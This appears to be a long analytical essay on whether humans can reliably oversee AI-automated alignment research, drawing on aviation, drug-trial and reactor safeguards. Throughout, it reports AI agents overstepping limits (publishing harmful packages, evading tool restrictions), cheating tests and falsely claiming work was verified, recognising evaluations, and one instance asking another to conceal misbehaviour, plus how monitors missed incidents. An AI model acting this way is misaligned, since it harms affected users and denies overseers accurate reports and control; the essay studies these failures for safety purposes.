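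In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in the public repository that most programmers use to install Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers later reran the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In follow-up questioning, it acknowledged possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

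The researchers also tested whether their new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. But a monitor that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated.

The same investigation also had a more encouraging result. When the researchers showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, those instances were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. Two copies of a model therefore don't always make the same mistake, and a copy may be a better reviewer if it has not read the other's reasoning.

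Anthropic depended on AI to find the incidents as well. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent and missed a set in which models had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is reassuring only if Claude does not also explain away signs that a system is real when it reviews transcripts. Anthropic has since given METR wide access for its own investigation, which provides a check that does not depend on Claude's judgement alone.

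Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these later cases much less severe than the summer's incidents.

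The cases described in detail arose in ordinary tasks such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Most were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and works around the obstacle when it should stop. Anthropic thought that clearer instructions might have prevented some of them. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. Persistence is a particular problem in a research agent, because an agent that gets around a restriction to complete a study may also produce a result that looks finished when it should have reported that the study could not be done.

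### How often models cheat or misreport

Developers publish some figures on this in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that accompany new models. Bowkis and colleagues cite two cards from April 2026. They cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 on how often that model tried to cheat on coding tasks it could not complete honestly, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on how often GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such a task. The table sets these figures beside more recent ones.

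| Model | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | Lied about having completed an impossible coding task | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Did something a user would strongly object to, in real coding tasks at OpenAI | 0.25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Went beyond the authorised target in a difficult or impossible task | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Went beyond the authorised target in the same test | 0% |
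| Claude Mythos 5 | Took a severely harmful action in a re-creation of its own incident | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Took a severely harmful action in the same re-creation | about 30% |

Rates from different tests are not comparable, because an impossible task puts a model under unusual pressure and the result also depends on definitions. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the testers switched to a stricter definition of deception for their impossible coding task after OpenAI had published the first results.

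The rate in real work is far lower, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that it is still one task in 400, and that OpenAI's examples include made-up research results. Forkast describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not. A supervisor who reads 400 research drafts and finds nothing wrong with 399 of them may well stop checking the equations.

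Cheating also distorts measurements of the model that cheats. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can handle, measured by how long they take people. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Estimates above 16 hours are unreliable in any case, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. Even so, a model can improve its results by exploiting a flaw in the test, which a faulty altimeter cannot do.

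None of these rates measures scheming. A model that fakes a result to complete a task, or breaks into a system to solve an exercise, may have no goal beyond the task. Anthropic (2025) makes a similar distinction in its assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models. The assessment excludes sycophancy and writing code that merely returns the answers a test expects. The September investigation found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

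Gaming might nevertheless lead to deception and sabotage. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. An experimental model in the study began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. The study shows that the link is possible, but an experimental model is weak evidence of how often it occurs in released models.

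### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI presented the fall from 48% to 0% in the table as a success when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, the company also found that Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh it alongside signs that the model knew about the evaluation.

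Transformer was more critical, reporting that Astra was remarkably aware of evaluations and that researchers found it harder to monitor than earlier models. Astra might behave well only to pass them. An older Anthropic experiment makes this plausible. Researchers asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment, and it misbehaved more when it said the situation was real.

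METR (2026) made the same point about future models when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It wrote that if the next models showed much less bad behaviour, it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It had particular reason to suspect this because the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thought the usual pre-release tests could not rule out such evasion, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

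This makes good results hard to interpret, though not worthless. A better-trained model and a model that is better at spotting tests can both score 0%. Researchers can tell them apart only with other evidence, such as what the model does in real work or what happens inside it during a test. OpenAI's coding simulation helps because it drew on real tasks. In that simulation, serious flags fell by half, a much smaller improvement than the fall to zero.

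Machines have behaved differently under test before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during the test. Researchers uncovered the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. Engineers wrote that software on purpose and could have explained how it worked, but a language model can learn what a test looks like without anyone programming it to.

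Poor results are easier to act on. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. So alignment tests can detect a problem in a frontier model and lead a company to give up a planned product. The decision also shows that a good result for one model does not carry over to the next, even within a month and under nearly the same name. It does not show how many problems the tests miss.

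### How one wrong verdict passes down a chain

Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, Agent N helps people assess Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The plan starts from an Agent 0 that is not scheming and requires each step to be small enough for the current agent to manage the research that its successor needs. At each step, people therefore have to determine whether the new agent is safe and whether they will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the agent after it.

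Suppose that Agent 0 builds the flawed honesty test from the earlier example, and Agent 1 passes because it hedges its lies. Agent 1 then joins the research staff. When one of its experiments on Agent 2 fails, it writes that the results appear broadly to support the conclusion, and busy readers accept this. It then designs a new measure of honesty that also counts hedged answers as honest. Agent 2 trains against this measure and learns to hedge even better. By the time Agent 3 is assessed, nobody uses the original test, and repairing it would not help because the mistake is now in the training, the measures and the agents that check them.

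Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage by agents in most of their argument because they think undetected mistakes are enough to cause a disaster. They expect measures designed by agents to have more hard-to-spot flaws than measures designed by people, and each flaw affects all the research that later relies on the measure.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the chain adds to the risk. The first model is safe, and after any safe model there is a 5% chance that its successor is misaligned and the company uses it anyway. If the chance were also 5% after a misaligned model, the risk for the tenth successor would be 5%. But a misaligned model helps to train and assess the next one, so the chance is probably higher. If it is 50%, the risk for the tenth successor is about 9%. If it is 90%, the risk is about 27%, and if it is 100%, meaning nobody ever corrects an error,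 the risk is about 40%.

The result depends heavily on whether something outside the chain can expose a bad verdict. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's, but in 2026 it learned of the problem from transcripts of what its models had done to real systems. It added tests for that behaviour, and the newer models did better on them. Engineers ordinarily learn from accidents this way, and it worked here because the accidents were small enough to learn from. A plan that depends on this process needs every serious mistake to show up in a minor incident first.

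### The Boeing 737 MAX and drug trials

Aviation and medicine do not always meet premise 4 either. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew did not know it existed. Boeing employees had also done part of the safety certification on behalf of the US regulator, even though Boeing had the most to gain from approval.

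Drug companies routinely pay for trials of their own products. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published all but one of them. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged 51% positive.

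These cases suggest that the difference is largely one of degree. Whether results are published selectively or produced by an agent that has learned what its reviewer accepts, the reader sees a run of good results and cannot tell what is missing. The conflict of interest is also the same. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product, an argument that would apply equally to an aircraft.

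In both industries, people eventually found out what had happened because they had evidence that the product could not influence. Investigators had the flight recorders, and Turner had the regulator's files. An AI company's transcripts are a rough equivalent, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal evidence in the summer's incidents. But a model, unlike MCAS or an antidepressant, can help write its own safety case and learn which results a journal will print. Boeing's engineers could mislead a regulator, though the regulator could hire other engineers with different habits and interests. A laboratory gets much less independence by replacing one copy of a model with another. A scheming model would also differ in kind from those earlier products, because it would have a reason to mislead the people who test it.

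### Whether scheming arises

Carlsmith replies that scheming might not arise by default in the models people want to use for alignment research, and that if it does, developers might detect or prevent it. Even if they can't, they might still get good, safe research out of a scheming model. Carlsmith finds this option frightening, since people would have to be very good at judging the research itself.

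The reply has force because a laboratory can judge an agent's work either by examining it directly or by studying how the agent behaves on tasks that people can check and inferring how it behaves on the rest. Carlsmith thinks studying behaviour can be extremely powerful if the model isn't scheming, even if researchers can see little of what happens inside it. Today's evidence fits the hopeful view fairly well, since it includes plenty of cheating, biased reasoning and recklessness but only scattered signs of concealment.

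Detection is the weaker part of the reply because, as METR points out, a laboratory that sees less and less misbehaviour may have prevented scheming or may have lost the ability to see it. Carlsmith also accepts that scheming would remove one reason for optimism, which is that many fields have trouble judging research done by AI, so companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem and alignment researchers could borrow their solutions. A scheming agent could do excellent work in chemistry and deliberately poor work on alignment, so its record in chemistry would not show whether its safety research can be trusted.

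## Judging new ideas is a different task from watching a familiar process

A laboratory could be certain that its agents were not scheming and still not know whether their research was right, so somebody has to read the research and decide. Premise 5 is that this person is watching a familiar process, as a pilot does during a landing approach.

Suppose a crew has calculated an approach speed of 140 knots, and the airspeed indicator shows 122. They are 18 knots too slow and need more thrust. Noticing this in time and correcting it smoothly takes skill, but the pilots already know what the speed should be.

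Now suppose a research agent writes a paper arguing that a new training method removes deception from language models. In its experiment, the share of deceptive answers fell from 18% to 0.4% over 2,000 questions. The agent explains that a model can deceive only if it keeps track of both the truth and the story it is telling, and that the training erases the story. A reviewer has no figure to compare with the 0.4%, because nobody has tried the method before. Either a real cure or a bad test could have produced it. The reviewer has to examine at least four things:

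- how the agent defined deception, since a model that misleads people with carefully chosen truths would pass a test that counts only false statements
- what the explanation assumes, for instance that models store the truth and the story separately
- whether the experiment bears on the claim, which it hardly does if the questions gave the model no reason to deceive anyone
- what is missing, such as a trial on a model that somebody had deliberately trained to deceive.

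Omissions are the hardest of these to catch, because nothing in the paper points to them. A pilot can follow a checklist of every item, but the reviewer has to think of the experiment the agent didn't run.

Pilots sometimes face the harder task too, as Casner's pilots did when the simulator left them with no correct airspeed reading. Researchers also monitor familiar things, such as whether a training run is still improving, but they can't approve the deception paper by monitoring alone.

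### A right number from the wrong method

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh (2026) describe watching scientists do both kinds of checking in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents handle ordinary lab work. One task was to label when a fruit fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. The lead researcher began with a quick plot of the two front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposite phase, something has gone wrong. The check works because the researcher knows what a walking fly looks like, just as a pilot glancing at the airspeed knows what it should be.

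But it does not catch everything. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, yet the program runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible.

In another task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent would have passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

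Reviewing the steps can be slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long, about the length of a research paper.

These cases come from one laboratory, so we can't tell from them how often such errors happen. Once the biologists looked at the steps, they could see that the agent had broken their field's settled rule for averaging over animals. The reviewer of the deception paper might have no such rule to check against, because a new method may not have any settled rules yet.

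### Confident reviewers of faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and code with a silent defect in two. Code with a silent defect passed the supplied tests, which the instructions said covered only basic functions. In one task, for example, a billing program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

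Participants easily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got in their checking.

| Stage of checking | Silent defects that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
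| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects without going through all these stages. Most people, then, did some checking. In 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases they had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't see what it meant. Automation bias doesn't fully describe this, since the term suggests that people would have found the error if they had looked.

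Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three programs had turned out. This feedback may have helped, or participants may just have got used to the tasks. People who judge whether a powerful model is safe have no comparable results to learn from.

The experiment used short tasks, planted defects and low stakes, and the share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate would probably differ in real work. But these reviewers had written requirements and could run the program as often as they liked, which made their job easier than judging the deception paper.

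### Experts judging research

Machine-learning researchers have tested their own reviewing twice at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, neither of which saw the other's reviews. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the committees.

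| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for talks and other special attention and the other chose 25, with three papers on both lists.

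This doesn't mean that half the accepted papers were wrong, because reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and interesting. In a follow-up survey of committee members, 48% of answers described the disputed paper as one that could have gone either way. For safety research, the more worrying disagreements are those in which one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, and the other missed it. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that this happened but not how often. Unfamiliarity with the work doesn't explain all the disagreement, since co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

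Agreement would not have proved the committees right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. For a better standard, they compared reviewers' scores with each paper's citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, scores had almost no relationship with later citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. That is mildly encouraging for safety, where a reviewer's main job is to stop bad work, although citations measure influence, not truth.

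Reviewers may find AI-written ideas especially hard to judge before anyone has tried them. In a 2024 experiment, experts in language processing rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from their colleagues. For a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a model or a human expert. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. After this work, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

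The models behind those ideas are now old, and newer ones may propose better research. But the experiment also showed that reviewers overrated the models' ideas more than their colleagues' when they had only the proposals to read. Finding that out took thousands of hours of work. It may not be possible to do that work safely for a proposal about how to control a model far more capable than today's.

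### When the expert's answer is wrong

A reviewer can also reject correct work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer the specialist had already worked out. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working by itself with web access, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than $3 each.

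Astra's score was lower at first because the organisers had marked several more answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

Such mistakes are common in tests of this kind. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, all of which contained flaws such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or marking errors. These flaws accounted for 63% of the error cases the experts examined.

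The physicists marked Astra's answers the way a pilot checks airspeed, by comparing a reading with an expected value. In this case the expected value was wrong, and the physicists noticed because the two numbers differed. If Astra had made the same mistake as the specialist, the numbers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again.

A calculation could also settle the dispute. In physics, a calculation with a checkable answer comes only after somebody has chosen a theory and the right question to ask about it. Chandra and colleagues did not score those earlier steps. They have the impression, which they say they cannot quantify, that agents are still poor at them and dwell on details that a physicist would find uninteresting. Two experts who disagree about whether the deception paper's definition is the right one cannot settle the disagreement by calculating more carefully.

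### Why agents' errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-made research to be harder for reviewers to catch than human errors, though reviewers miss some of those too. They give five reasons: agents are trained on human approval, make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, share more weaknesses with one another than human researchers do, produce far more research, and may one day rely on arguments that no person can follow. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

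Training on approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers are worst at spotting. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but an agent can go through much more of this selection than a person does in a career. Si, Hashimoto and Yang found that the model's ideas looked better on paper than they proved in practice, which fits this argument, though nobody tested whether training on approval was the cause. The argument is weaker where developers can train an agent on something other than opinion, such as a calculation with a known answer.

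Bowkis and colleagues give an example of an unfamiliar mistake. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent's choice of words could reveal to a model that it is being tested, and a human reviewer would not think to check for that. It would also be strange for a biologist to let one fly stand for a whole group. But programmers were making off-by-one errors long before there were agents, and some of the mistakes in the physics test look like ones a student would make. For example, two models took formulas from a paper about five dimensions and used them unchanged in a four-dimensional problem. A strange mistake may even be easier to spot, if someone reads the step where it occurs.

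When they worked on the same physics problem without the web, models from three different companies all calculated lengths where they needed areas. One problem is only slight evidence that models share weaknesses, and people share errors too, as the long belief in the aether shows. Still, a laboratory that replaces one company's agent with another's may get less independence than it expects.

The NeurIPS experiments are somewhat reassuring about volume, because reviewing became no less consistent as submissions grew more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021. But by then the conference had recruited more than 9,000 people to its committees, and the number of people who can judge alignment research can't grow as fast as the number of agents. Reviewing has since shown signs of strain. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, reports that a later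 check found 100 made-up citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, although a reviewer can catch a made-up citation by looking it up. Volume also causes a problem that consistency tests would not detect, because a safety assessment that draws on a thousand studies has many more places where a shared assumption could go unnoticed.

Arguments that nobody can follow are still only a prediction. The physicists could see that Astra was right once they rechecked their work. If an argument is a mathematical proof, a computer can verify every step without any person reading it, but this doesn't show whether the theorem's definition of deception is the one people care about. The possibility of arguments nobody can follow is the most speculative of the five reasons, but it would also be the most serious, because neither more time nor more practice would help the reviewer.

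### Help from other AI systems

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help reviewers judge work they could not judge alone. One method splits the review into smaller tasks. In the deception example, one assistant could check the code, another the statistics, and a third whether the questions match the definition. In another method, debate, one AI system defends the paper and another attacks it, and the human judge only has to decide the point on which they disagree.

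Debate is promising because it rewards a system for finding omissions. The attacker might point out that none of the 2,000 questions gave the model anything to gain by deceiving. The reviewer might never have thought of this but could confirm it by reading some of the questions.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that when the task is split into smaller questions, some of those questions will still need judgement. For example, if the agent adds an experiment on a small model trained to deceive, experts could reasonably disagree about how much the result tells us about a much larger model that learned to deceive by itself. Splitting the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

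The other obstacle is combining the answers. Suppose the paper's conclusion needs five claims to be true, and a reviewer correctly gives each a 90% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 90%. If no two of them can be false at once, it is only 50%. So even a reviewer who judges every claim correctly can't tell whether the chance is 50% or 90% without knowing how the claims are related. Debate works best on a chain of deductions, where one invalid step is enough to refute the argument, and safety assessments rarely have that structure.

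Carlsmith accepts that these methods may work only up to a point. A crowd of untrained people probably could not judge new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided, and experts might be equally unable to judge superhuman research. But Carlsmith's plan first aims to automate research at the level of the best human experts, who already judge one another's work. Judging research at that level is much easier than judging a superintelligence, though the NeurIPS results suggest that it would still not be easy.

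### Judging how the work was done

Reviewers can also look at how an agent reached its result, as the biologists did. Many systems make this difficult. Emami and colleagues sorted 19 AI systems for scientific research by the main way people give them feedback. In the largest group, which has seven systems, people choose the question and then judge the finished product. A person in that role would have approved the work of the agent that measured one fly.

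Staying closer to the work can help. Emami and colleagues describe a theoretical computer scientist who wrote a paper with Google's Gemini 3 Pro over eight rounds of prompts. The scientist pointed out earlier work that the model had missed and corrected a false assumption in one step of the proof. Emami and colleagues think the same process without an expert would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. But the scientist already knew the theorem and had just never found time to publish it, so had something to compare the draft with.

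It would help if agents flagged decisions that needed a second opinion. Emami and colleagues let an agent built on GPT-5 mini, a small and now outdated model, ask the user questions and encouraged it to do so. It asked one question across ten research tasks. When they required it to ask before every action, it asked 92 and scored 0.24, compared with 0.39 for an agent that could not ask. The replies were automatic messages telling it to continue, so the lower score does not show that real answers would have been useless. The more informative result is that the agent asked only once when asking was optional, though a newer model might do better.

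Carlsmith suggests judging an agent by its behaviour on tasks that people can check, which could be done one level of difficulty at a time. Suppose people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2, which would give them some evidence of how far to trust it on level 3. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that an agent that had learned to produce whatever looks right to people would also do well at levels 1 and 2, where the answers that look right to people are the correct ones. It would fail only at level 3, where people couldn't detect the failure.

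Researchers can test for this to some extent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that only specialists can answer. Non-specialists would use AI help to judge an agent's answers, and the experimenters would compare their verdicts with the specialists'. An agent whose answers only looked right would fool the non-specialists but not the specialists. Carlsmith hopes to improve the judging of conceptual research by having agents run huge numbers of experiments like this one, along with studies of what happens inside models.

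This is a good reason to automate the empirical part of alignment first. But experiments can only show that a method works where somebody knows the answer, and progress on checkable work may do little for work that is harder to check. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending research in theoretical physics, compared 209 pairs of answers that models gave with and without tools. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. The pattern varied between models, but if it holds in alignment research, better tools will mean that a larger proportion of the remaining errors are the kind reviewers find hardest to judge.

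### Conceptual judgement in ordinary science

Another reader questioned whether empirical work can come first at all, because ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. The reader had found two very different figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The reader thought one of the methods measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, and that its users had unknowingly assumed this was the same as reabsorption. Repeating both experiments would only produce the same two figures, and someone who trusted only experiments might conclude that biology is messy. The reader expected at least some of Carlsmith's own examples of empirical alignment research to contain mistakes of this kind.

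Carlsmith agreed that science needs such thinking but answered that the essay defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate a claim, not by the thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, yet physicists could test it. Similarly, once somebody suggests that the two methods measure different things, biologists can design an experiment to find out.

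The reader replied that this works only when the AI suggests something. A reviewer who asks whether a paper is missing an important idea can usually check any idea the AI names, but has nothing to check if the AI answers that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought other sciences would face the same difficulty and have to solve it, at least if the AI is not scheming.

Carlsmith has the stronger argument about definitions, and much alignment research is testable in this sense. But the reader's last point applies to the deception paper, whose worst fault may be the lack of an experiment that nobody thought of. Alignment researchers can't count on a later failure to reveal that gap safely.

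### What practice could restore

Skill still matters a good deal. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because the experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is expected. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Employers would have good reason to worry about deskilling if years of relying on agents reduced advanced programmers to a beginner's level of skill.

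But staying in practice would not have been enough. The advanced programmers still failed to fix more than two in five of the defects, in short programs with written requirements. Deskilling cannot explain the other failures either. The 2014 NeurIPS committees reviewed papers years before language models could write one, and the physicists with mistakes in their solutions were specialists working on problems they had chosen. Simulator training restores an ability that a rusty pilot once had. A reviewer of the deception paper could be in full practice and still be unable to tell whether the method works, because nobody has yet learned how to judge such a claim reliably.

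## Which safeguards can be rebuilt for research

In addition to practice, people in flying, medicine and nuclear power rehearse failures, plant mistakes, switch tools off without warning, limit where automation may operate and investigate accidents. These safeguards depend on different premises of the analogy, so a laboratory may be able to use some of them even where others fail.

### Minimum recent practice

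An airline pilot in the United States must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in a type of aircraft within the past 90 days to serve on its crew. *Pilot qualification*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, lets pilots do this in an approved simulator. Those who fall short must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot must certify their proficiency and may require further manoeuvres first.

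Reactor operators are required to practice more. Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter and pass an operating test every year. An operator who works fewer shifts must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full plant tour, before returning. These requirements may change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission presentation, announced a revision of the licensing rules, and Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that a September proposal would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible.

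A minimum like this relies on premise 1, because someone has to know which activity preserves the skill. The pilots' rule counts takeoffs and landings but doesn't require anyone to navigate without the flight computer, which Casner's pilots found so difficult. Someone also has to check that the practice happens. Gan and Gan report that the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not tell how often pilots were doing so.

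For research, Gan and Gan suggest copying three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without AI, and a supervised return for reviewers who fall below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the share of errors reviewers need to catch, not by hours worked. This should be feasible for finding bugs or statistical mistakes. For choosing research problems, a laboratory could count the hours of unaided work but would have no good way to tell whether they helped.

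### Simulator sessions with staged failures

Simulators let people practise for events that are too rare or dangerous to practise for real. The European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, according to Ong and colleagues. The standard programme for US reactor operators lists 27 operations and faults, such as a loss of coolant or control rods that won't move. Where these apply to their plant, operators must go through 12 of them every year and the others every two years. They can do many of them on a simulator if it behaves like their plant and has a similar control panel.

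Simulation can teach skills well. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. But people may learn the exercise more than the skill. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a simulator. The pilots responded well when these events happened as they had in training, but when the events were unexpected, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely.

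Trainers could make a research simulator by stopping a real project halfway. With the flawed honesty test described earlier, trainees would join in April, just before a second team adopts the test. They could read transcripts, question the agents and run small experiments, and after a week they would have to approve or reject the test. This is easier to build than a flight simulator in one respect, because many alignment experiments already run on computers and trainees could run real ones.

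Deciding which failures to stage is harder. Engineers can list what can go wrong with a reactor because the process is familiar (premise 5). Nobody has a comparable list for models more capable than today's. Staging mistakes the laboratory has already made is worthwhile because new staff will not have seen them, but the 2013 result suggests varying them each time.

### Taking the AI away without warning

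Ong and colleagues propose unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI in clinics where its use has become routine, to see whether staff can still work safely. They take the idea from *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024), but the drills in that paper test whether a person recognises mistakes in AI advice. They are meant to detect over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as trusting AI advice when one would have decided better alone. The two tests measure different abilities, because a doctor might work well with the software off and still accept its mistakes when it is on.

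A surprise break relies on premise 2 because someone must be able to take over, but researchers can't finish their agents' work by hand. A laboratory could instead withdraw the AI from the review. On a day nobody knows in advance, the reviewers would receive ten studies without the AI assistant's comments. A second group would review the same studies as usual, so no decision would have to depend on the unaided verdicts.

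This would show how much the reviewers' decisions depend on the assistant, but not whether that dependence is harmful. The studies are live and nobody knows yet which are sound, so if the two groups disagree, either could be right.

### Planted errors

Planting errors deliberately removes that problem. Premise 3 then holds because whoever planted an error knows where it is. Airport X-ray systems do this by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags and recording whether the screener reacts.

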